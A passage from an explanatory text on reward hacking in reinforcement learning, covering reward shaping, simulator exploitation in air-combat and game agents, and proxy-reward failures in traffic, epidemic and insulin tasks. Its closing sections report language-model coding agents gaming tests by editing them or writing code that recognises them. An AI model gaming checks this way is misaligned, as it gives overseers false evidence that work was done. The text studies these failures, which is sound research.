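Patching a reward can also make a policy perform worse. When Selmonaj and colleagues changed the fighting policy's reward to penalise both the aircraft that fired on a friend and the one it hit, friendly fire fell, but the aircraft became more cautious and more battles ended in draws.

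#### Overshooting and flying too low

Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a US military research competition in simulated F-16 combat, started with a particularly sparse reward. As Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the simulator rewarded only damage. To cause damage, an aircraft had to hold its opponent inside a cone two degrees wide, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The team added rewards for good positions and for closing in from behind.

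A reward for closing speed can encourage an aircraft to fly past its target, which then has a clear shot from behind. Pope and colleagues therefore reduced the reward at short range and added a penalty for getting too close. They added another penalty that takes effect at around 1,300 feet, above the 1,000-foot floor at which an aircraft loses the match. They applied this altitude penalty to three policies with different flying styles, and then to a higher-level policy that switched between them. Each of the three policies had already learned to avoid the ground, but a risky sequence of switches could still have brought the aircraft too low. Pope and colleagues present these reward terms as guards against foreseeable mistakes.

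### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In all these cases designers had to guess how large each payment should be. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that does not depend on such guesses for its safety. It starts with a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

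F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a much higher potential and pays when it moves back.

To see the effect on the return, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels a term from the third, and so on down the line. After T steps only two terms survive:

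γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded and the task goes on forever, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. The shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the policies' ranking. This meets even the strict condition in Skalse and colleagues' theorem on open sets of policies.

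Suppose an agent starts at a midpoint with a potential of 10. One step away is a state near the goal with a potential of 20, and one more step from there finishes the task and earns 40 points. The discount factor is 0.9. A careless designer awards 10 points for each move from the midpoint to the nearer state and deducts nothing for moving back. Moving back and forth forever then earns 10 points every second step, for a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.81), or about 52.6. Going straight to the goal earns 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so the best policy never finishes the task.

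With potential-based shaping, the step forward earns 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 points and the step back earns 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11. One loop earns 8 + 0.9 × (−11) = −1.9, the same as waiting at the midpoint for two steps. Finishing the task, with a potential of zero at the end, earns 8 + 0.9 × (40 − 20) = 26, while looping forever earns −10. The difference is 36, which is the value of finishing without shaping.

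The same idea would remove the incentive to farm shields in StarCraft. If the potential were the negative of the enemies' total remaining health and shields, damage would earn points and regeneration would take them away. Most of the step-by-step terms in the air-combat rewards instead give points for being in a good position rather than for reaching a better one.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward may lead to a worse policy, except for potential-based shaping, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it. They traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping rewards to terms that did not come from a potential. The guarantee may fail in tasks that end. If a time limit stops the agent in a state with a high potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and rewards the agent for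 being there. Setting the potential to zero at the end avoids this.

#### What potential-based shaping cannot do

This method leaves the best policy unchanged, including any faults in it. In CoastRunners, a potential that rises along the course might help a boat learn faster, but if staying in the lagoon earns the most points under the original score, it will still be the best policy after shaping.

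A civilian example illustrates both the method and this limit. Mollinga and van Hoof (2020), in *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, trained a program to guide aircraft across a simulated airspace. The base reward gives an aircraft 1 point for reaching its desired altitude, speed and heading, deducts 1 for coming too close to another aircraft, and deducts 100 for a crash. When no other aircraft is near, the potential rises as an aircraft approaches its desired settings. When two aircraft are too close, it rises as they move apart.

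The simulator created aircraft in pairs that would collide unless the controller acted. Over a simulated day with normal traffic, the better of two network designs had a median of zero crashes and prevented 89.8 per cent of potential conflicts. With 50 per cent more traffic, the median was one crash. Both designs used shaping, so comparing them does not show how much shaping contributed.

The controller also made about 64 unnecessary manoeuvres per aircraft on average. One aircraft would climb to avoid another, start to descend, come too close again and climb once more. Mollinga and van Hoof attribute this to the controller's inputs, which indicated that another aircraft was nearby but not exactly how far away it was. The base reward also included no penalty for manoeuvres, and potential-based shaping could not add one.

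The method also depends on a sensible potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding this kind of shaping has the same effect as giving the learner particular initial estimates of how good each action is. The potential is in effect a first guess about the value of each state. A good guess saves time, but the learner has to correct a bad one through experience. The guarantee concerns which policy is best, and a training run that ends too early may not find that policy.

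### Starting with easier tasks

*Curriculum learning* deals with sparse rewards by changing the task instead of the reward. The agent first practises an easy version, in which it succeeds often enough to learn, and then moves on to harder ones. In the example with the 20 switches, a designer could start with 19 already in position and leave the program to find the last, which takes two random tries on average. The next stage leaves two switches to the program, which has already learned one of them, and so on. The program needs about 40 tries in all instead of a million, and the only reward is still for having all 20 in position. But the designer must know the right positions of the other switches to set up the early stages.

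The Johns Hopkins team that ran the AlphaDogfight simulator trained its own agents with a curriculum instead of shaping. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) object that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and that it limits the search for the best policy, because the developer has specified part of the solution in advance. Their agents trained against earlier versions of themselves. The system favoured more skilled opponents and periodically measured the new agent's share of wins. When that share was high enough, it saved a copy of the agent as a future opponent and moved the task one step closer to the full game. DeMay and colleagues say that a well-designed curriculum can remove the need for shaping, but the designer has to create a series of scenarios that gradually turn into the real task.

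Other teams combined the two methods. Pope and colleagues began with easy scripted opponents and introduced stronger ones once their agent was winning more than half its matches. They kept their shaping terms throughout. Selmonaj and colleagues used five levels, starting with opponents that hovered in one place and ending with a mixture of previously trained policies. Their fighting policy performed better with this curriculum than when they trained it directly on the third level.

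A curriculum also affects how reliably a high win rate indicates skill. Li, Gao and colleagues adjusted the opponents' difficulty as the agent improved, and trained a comparison version against opponents of fixed difficulty. They attribute the comparison version's high win rate in training mainly to overfitting, as it had learned to beat one particular strategy.

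## Errors in the simulator

The air-combat agents described so far all learned in simulators, because learning by trial and error in real aircraft would be slow and deadly. But a simulator can incorrectly predict the result of an action. A policy can then earn a high reward in simulation and be useless outside it, even if the reward describes exactly what the designers want. Gaining reward through a simulator's errors or omissions is called *simulator exploitation*.

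### Why training needs simulators

Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes US Army research on "artificial commanders", which learned to lead an attack across a dry riverbed. One version trained in a modified StarCraft II, which ran 12,800 battles, or 8 million training steps, a day. The agents needed more than 40 million steps to perform satisfactorily, so training took at least five days.

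Another version used OpSim, a military planning simulator, and its agent fought 212,000 battles in 44 hours. The mission takes about eight hours in real time, so fighting that many full-length battles one after another would take more than 190 years.

In early experiments, the agents exploited an error that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The reward in the StarCraft version included 10 points for crossing the riverbed, which was passable in only a few places. This reward is sensible for the mission, but an agent that can drive tanks over impassable terrain may earn it by a route that no real tank could follow.

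Such errors also make test results hard to interpret. In OpSim, the trained commander lost 0.4 units per battle on average, compared with about 4 for one that followed rules from military doctrine. Both fought in the simulator where the trained commander had learned to fight. Any exploitable errors would probably have favoured the trained commander, which had 212,000 battles in which to find them.

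### StarCraft, hide-and-seek and Doom

Rewarding StarCraft agents only for winning removes the incentive to farm enemy shields, but it does not ensure the agents do the fighting. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without shaping rewards. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win battles. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents controlled them. The simulator then returned control of the units to StarCraft's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting.

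The reward was correct, since the designers wanted victories. But the agents had learned only to leave, and this could not be seen from a graph of their rewards. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

The hide-and-seek agents exploited the simulator's physics. After the researchers enclosed the playground, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps. Later, the seekers learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, so that the seekers could no longer use it.

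The simulator in the Doom experiment was itself made with machine learning. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one neural network to compress each frame of the game into a short code, and another to predict the next code from the current one and the player's action. The two networks formed a *world model*, a learned imitation of the game. A small third network then learned to play entirely inside this model.

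The player had to avoid monsters' fireballs. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the world model from shooting during some attempts. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, though neither method works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The agent had access to the prediction network's internal memory, so it could learn which movements changed that memory in useful ways. The world model was also least reliable in situations unlike its training data, and searching for high reward could lead the agent into them. A world model that is accurate in ordinary play can therefore still be a poor environment for training an agent.

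### The AlphaDogfight Trials

It is harder to tell whether an agent has exploited a simulator when the agent's behaviour might also work in reality, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether programs could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered, including small companies, a university research institute and Lockheed Martin. Their agents fought those of the Johns Hopkins organisers in the first two events and each other in the later ones.

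Each fight was one against one and lasted up to 300 seconds. The cone described earlier took the place of a gun, and the rate of damage depended on the distance d, in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500, for d from 500 to 3,000

The damage rate is 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so an aircraft can do damage five times as fast at the shorter distance. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or flew too low. The rules Pope and colleagues set out do not mention a penalty for a collision or a near miss.

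In the semi-finals in August 2020, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. Its agent, Falco, turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two closed and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding.

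Falco had trained for about five weeks against 102 other agents. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, explained its accuracy in *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article on the trials. Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to do so 50 times a second. Heron's method also put more emphasis on smooth flight. When Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent flew nose to nose, both did damage, but Falco gained whenever the other agent's aim slipped for a fraction of a second.

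Falco then fought a human pilot, call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft first met. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes and took the fight lower. Heron's earlier agents had flown below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations, but Heron had since trained Falco not to. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, often with shots from head-on or from the side.

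#### Reward hacking or good play?

DeMay and colleagues point out that the agents' wins over expert pilots involved "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the errors of a real sensor. Such accuracy matters a great deal when an agent must keep its nose within about one degree of a moving target. The organisers designed the pilot's display to provide similar information, but Banger still had to read it and react. One unrealistic feature helped Banger, who did not have to endure the physical strain of hard turns.

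The simulator also left out the safety rules that pilots follow in training. These rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may shoot. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger said following the rules had built habits that the AI could exploit.

Javorsek also told The Next Web that Falco might have been exploiting the simulator by "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered. But a tactic that people avoid in training can still be a good one in a real war, where the training limits would not apply. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that kind of head-on shot at an enemy.

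An agent hacks its reward when meeting the stated objective causes it to miss the intended outcome. Falco's stated objective was to win simulated dogfights, which was also the intended outcome within the contest. Calling its tactic a reward hack would require evidence that the tactic fails in real combat. It might fail, because real aircraft can collide and real sensors make errors, and both would make a head-on pass at 100 feet riskier. Researchers could test this directly by giving Falco noisy, delayed information and a gun that fires bullets, penalising collisions, and checking whether the tactic still wins. DeMay and colleagues report no such test. Falco's tactic is therefore best described as good play under unrealistic rules, and the 5–0 score is weak evidence about how a real fight would go.

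### What the X-62A flights changed

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI agents in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carried a safety pilot. The agents first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it does not describe.

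The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

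The Washington Times (2024) notes that the agent that beat Banger had not yet learned to follow pilots' safety rules. The X-62A team, however, trained and tested its agents to comply with combat training rules, avoid collisions and keep a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

These flights showed that learned policies could control a real fighter at close quarters within safety limits. They did not test the tactic that won in 2020, because the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, whereas Falco sometimes passed its opponents at 100 feet. When DefenseScoop published its article, the defence department had not told it who won the live dogfights. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that in DARPA's work the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test".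 It is unclear from this how much of the advantage came from the test's structure. The live dogfighting demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA.

### Why an imperfect simulator is almost always exploitable

In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gave a formal definition of the problem. A *transition model* specifies the probability of each possible next state after each action. Let T be the transition model of the real world and T′ that of the simulator, and suppose that both worlds use the same reward. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under T. The two models are *exploitable* relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

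J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, π is better in reality, but π′ scores higher in the simulator. The definition has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, except that the transition models differ instead of the rewards. The AlphaDogfight simulator would be exploitable if, for example, head-on attacks beat patient manoeuvring in the simulator but did worse in reality.

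The main result also resembles the one for rewards. If Π contains an open set, then two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies in Π identically or one of them gives all those policies the same return. This still holds when Π includes only policies close to the best, or only policies that rarely act at random.

A policy's return is a linear function of the reward but not of the transition probabilities, so the proof for rewards does not carry over directly. The proof for simulator errors instead considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the return in the simulator and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. Otherwise, the two returns always rise and fall together within the open set. Because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, its values on an open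 set determine it everywhere, and the two models must then rank every policy the same way.

For any exploitable pair of models, it is possible to construct a proxy reward that is hackable in the real world and reverses the ranking of the same two policies. However, a hackable pair of rewards does not always have a corresponding exploitable pair of models. Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons, and the true reward is given for pressing the first and the proxy reward for pressing the second. These rewards are hackable. But if neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state, an error in predicting the next state cannot change any policy's return, so no simulator is exploitable.

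The reassuring theorem about finite sets of policies does not carry over from rewards to simulators, because its conditions do not guarantee that some simulator loses information without reversing any ranking. The paper's counterexample is harmless, however. Every possible transition model ranks its three policies correctly, so no simulator can lose information about their order.

#### How far ahead it is safe to plan

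Under this definition, a simulator counts as exploitable even if it reverses the ranking of two nearly equal policies. The paper therefore also defines *ε-exploitability*, which requires one policy to be better than another by more than ε in the real world but worse by more than ε in the simulator. It then examines how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes possible.

The answer depends on the simulator's largest error, δ. For each state and action, compare the real and simulated probabilities of every next state, and take half the sum of the absolute differences. The largest result over all states and actions is δ. The planning distance is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no ε-exploitation is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

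H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A simulator with a largest error of 0.01 is safe for an effective horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires reducing the largest error to 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate.

The paper's worst case, adapted here to an aircraft, shows where the 11 comes from. The aircraft earns 1 point for every step in the air and nothing after a crash. In reality, one control setting is safe and the other causes a crash with probability 0.01 at each step, but the simulator swaps the two. With an effective horizon of 11, the dangerous setting earns 11 points in the simulator and 10 in reality, a difference of exactly 1. With an effective horizon of 1,001, it earns 1,001 points in the simulator and 91 in reality.

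Lockheed Martin's agent had a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. Its flying policies acted 50 times a second, so 100 steps covered only two seconds of flight. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee would require an error of at most about 0.0001.

Few real simulators could meet this condition. The measure δ does not account for how close a wrong prediction is to the right one. If a simulator always places an aircraft one grid square away from its true position, δ is 1, the largest possible value, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. The measure also depends on the worst state, so the Doom world model's accuracy in ordinary play would not reduce δ. The theory also requires a finite number of states, but an aircraft's position and speed vary continuously. Exploitation is possible but not certain beyond the safe horizon, and a simulator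 may work well at much longer horizons.

Small errors can still add up quickly. Pope and colleagues found that the same neural network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different types of graphics processor. Over many decisions, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. They made the results more consistent by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two.

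### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to fix each error when somebody finds it. But the hide-and-seek agents found new errors after the researchers fixed earlier ones. Designers therefore also need methods that work against errors they do not yet know about.

One way to make it harder for an agent to exploit simulator errors is to randomise the simulator, so that the agent trains in many slightly different worlds. Suppose an ordinary tactic earns 50 points in every version, while an exploit earns 100 points in versions with a certain bug and nothing in the others. The exploit has the higher average only if the bug appears in more than half of the versions. Pope and colleagues planned to add randomisation and imperfect information to their simulator before moving to real aircraft.

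Randomisation does not fix an error that every version shares. Varying the terrain or the number of enemies in StarCraft would not have removed the incentive to leave the area, because the built-in AI would still have taken over at the boundary. Goecks and colleagues recommend varying terrain, equipment and locations, but say it is still unclear how much variety training needs.

Designers can also adjust a simulator to match measurements of the real system, or make it pessimistic by treating poorly understood situations as bad outcomes. A pessimistic world model might have kept the Doom agent away from situations that were rare in the training data. But pessimism requires an estimate of where the model is unreliable. The handover in StarCraft happened every time, so an uncertainty estimate would probably not have flagged it.

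A more detailed simulator has fewer errors for an optimiser to exploit, but it usually runs more slowly. The flight model in the AlphaDogfight Trials took so much computing that it limited the speed of Lockheed Martin's training, and some policies took up to a month to train. With a simulator ten times slower, the same training could take most of a year. The detail also has to be in the parts of the simulator that the optimiser could exploit. The AlphaDogfight simulator modelled the aerodynamics of an F-16 closely, but it left out sensor errors and represented the gun as a cone.

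Real-world trials can reveal errors that nobody thought to simulate, but they are few and expensive. A fault that appears in one flight in ten has about an 11 per cent chance of not appearing in 21 flights. The X-62A's software also changed during its test flights, so the earlier flights are weaker evidence about the final version.

Training in the real world does not prevent exploitation either. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, had to build an electronic circuit that produced a steady wave. The circuits were built in real hardware, and one received a nearly perfect score. The researchers found that it was a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output at a time, and the signals were stable enough over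 that period to pass. This exploit used real physics, so a perfect simulator would have allowed it too.

Goecks and colleagues suggest improving simulators by using reinforcement learning to find faults, as their own agents did with the impassable terrain. But they say researchers often miss such exploits during training and discover them only when they examine the trained policy closely. They consider visualisation tools essential for this and say better ones are needed.

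This method mainly finds errors that raise the reward. If a simulator makes a good tactic look useless, for example by exaggerating how easily an enemy can detect an aircraft, the agent will learn to avoid that tactic. Its behaviour may then look sensible, and observers would have no reason to suspect the simulator.

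## What happens as the optimiser gets stronger: traffic, epidemic and insulin control

A flaw in a reward or a simulator causes trouble only if the optimiser finds behaviour that exploits it. A weak optimiser may miss the flaw and do roughly what the designers wanted, so a reward that worked with one system can fail with a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by giving the same flawed rewards to agents with different amounts of *optimisation power*, by which they mean the range of policies an agent can effectively search. This range depends on the size of the agent's neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its sensors.

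### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, a program controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of restrictions, on a five-level scale, for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the insulin task, it chooses a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

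For these tasks they wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents on them, and used a true reward only to evaluate the results. The proxies contain three kinds of error:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy counts the right things but misjudges their relative importance. For example, a designer wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, but sets too small a penalty for the hard acceleration that causes emissions.
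- **Wrong concept.** The proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time as a measure of congestion.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

The table shows what happened as the agents' networks grew.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Error | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
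|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
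| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky flying too small | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, including one of the four with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts. These are too few cases to support a general rule. They also can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail, because the researchers made these proxies flawed on purpose.

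Researchers still use the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks to test ways of writing and repairing rewards. Recent examples are *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026).

### The car that never merges

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed instead of commuting time where a slip road joins a motorway. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the other vehicles slightly, while agents with larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. The motorway traffic no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

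Suppose there are 20 cars (the numbers in this example are invented). If one of them merges, all 20 slow to 25 metres per second, so the average speed is 25. If it stays stopped on the slip road, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second and the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. The proxy, average speed, is therefore higher when the car is stranded.

Suppose that each car has 1,500 metres to travel. After a merge, every journey takes 60 seconds. If one car waits, the other 19 take 50 seconds each, and the average journey time stays below 60 seconds only if the waiting car finishes within 250 seconds. If it takes an hour, the average is about 228 seconds. If it never moves, the average grows without limit.

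Whether stranding a car scores higher than merging under the proxy also depends on the amount of traffic. With six cars, stranding one gives an average speed of 5 × 30 / 6 = 25, the same as merging. With fewer than six, merging scores higher. A designer who tested this reward on a nearly empty road would see sensible driving.

### Sudden failures

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. In the five harmful cases, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of them, true reward fell sharply at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, after abrupt changes in physics such as water freezing.

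The merging example suggests how a gradual increase in power can cause an abrupt change. Suppose that a very small network cannot hold a car still reliably, so the car creeps forward, makes the motorway traffic brake, and earns less proxy reward than it would by merging. Larger networks are better at both merging and stranding the car, but stranding improves faster. At some size, stranding earns more than merging, and training settles on it instead. The highest achievable proxy reward rises smoothly at that point, but the average commuting time jumps. In the experiments, though, the proxy reward also rose quickly at the threshold. A developer who could see only the proxy would probably have thought the system was improving.

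Pan and colleagues write that there is "little prior warning" of phase transitions. They conclude that extrapolating from the behaviour of smaller systems is not enough to ensure safety, and propose a test for detecting the policies that result from these transitions.

A larger network does not always make a more capable agent, so they also varied three other kinds of power, each in one task:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too small a penalty for jerky flying, the proxy and true rewards at first rose together. With further training, the true reward fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless because larger networks did not cause the same problem.
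- **Precision.** In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
- **Sensors.** In the epidemic task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

These checks support the general pattern, but each comes from a single task. The last two also differ from the main result, because the true reward fell without any clear gain in the proxy.

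### Whose objective is the true one?

The harm is easier to dispute in the epidemic and insulin tasks. The epidemic proxy covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of infection may provoke public unrest.

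Many public health officials might call the same policy a success. It scores low because political cost has a large weight in the true reward. In the version Liu and colleagues use, that weight is 10, the same as for infections, while the level of restrictions has a weight of only 0.1. The proxy omits political cost, so it leaves out one of the two most heavily weighted terms. Omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so there is no sharp line between a wrong concept and wrong weights.

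In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerous glucose levels. The true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, including insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient who could afford it might still prefer the larger networks' treatment.

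Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the two roles in *Correlated Proxies*, making health risk the true reward and giving the agent a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin. This is a clearer example of reward hacking, because the agent saves money by letting the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range.

In one of the Riverraid cases, making the optimiser stronger did no harm. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, and flying well raised both rewards because the plane survived long enough to earn points by passing checkpoints. Even here, some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so that it stayed alive without shooting.

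### Why a high correlation gave false comfort

These failures can occur even when the proxy is strongly correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each agent, once very early in training and once when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually strongly positive, and it was lower but still high in the trained agents. Only the merging task that used speed as a proxy for commuting time had a negative correlation.

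The most closely correlated pairs of rewards showed no reward hacking, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. But some pairs with a clear positive correlation also showed reward hacking.

A correlation describes only the situations in which someone measured it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy and the true reward are both +1 in half of ordinary situations and both −1 in the other half. In one situation in a million, the proxy is 2 and the true reward is −100. The correlation over all situations is about 0.995, but an optimiser that can reach the rare situation every time, as in the example with the 20 switches, will get an average true reward of −100.

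Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks. For each task, they chose a reference policy, such as an imitation of human driving, and confirmed that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under it. The correlation held in the merging task because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. They then trained agents on the proxy alone. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

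| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In every task, training on the proxy made the outcome much worse than not training at all. With the right reward, the same kind of agent could have improved on the reference policy (last column). The optimised agents spent their time in situations that were very rare under the reference policy, such as a car stopped indefinitely on a slip road, where the proxy no longer correlated with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as doing worse than the reference policy after optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. They derive a remedy from this definition, which is to limit how far a new policy may depart from the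 reference.

### Do newer systems hack more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as systems grew, unless developers took countermeasures. Much stronger optimisers now work on the same tasks. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write policies as computer programs and revise them after seeing the results. These policies earned more reward than standard reinforcement learning in the traffic and insulin tasks, and in the epidemic task the language model needed less than a sixtieth of the simulated experience. The study compared how well each method maximises a given reward, and did not examine whether the reward was a good one.

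Most of the recent evidence on how capability affects reward hacking comes from language models that write software. Automated tests are the proxy, and a model can pass them without doing the job, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them.

#### Evidence of a rise

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on realistic tasks that involved many files. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of these tasks, but on only 2.9 per cent of a set of simpler problems. The trend did not hold within every company's models, since newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

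A year later, Ozer and Nti ran a similar experiment with 20 small programming tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of attempts. The instructions told the models to follow the specification but also said that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority, seven models made 280 attempts without cheating. Capability alone cannot explain these results, because the extra sentence did not make the models more or less capable. Much of the cheating seems to have depended on how the models resolved conflicting instructions.

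#### Evidence of a decline, or of no trend

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, but no model eliminated it.

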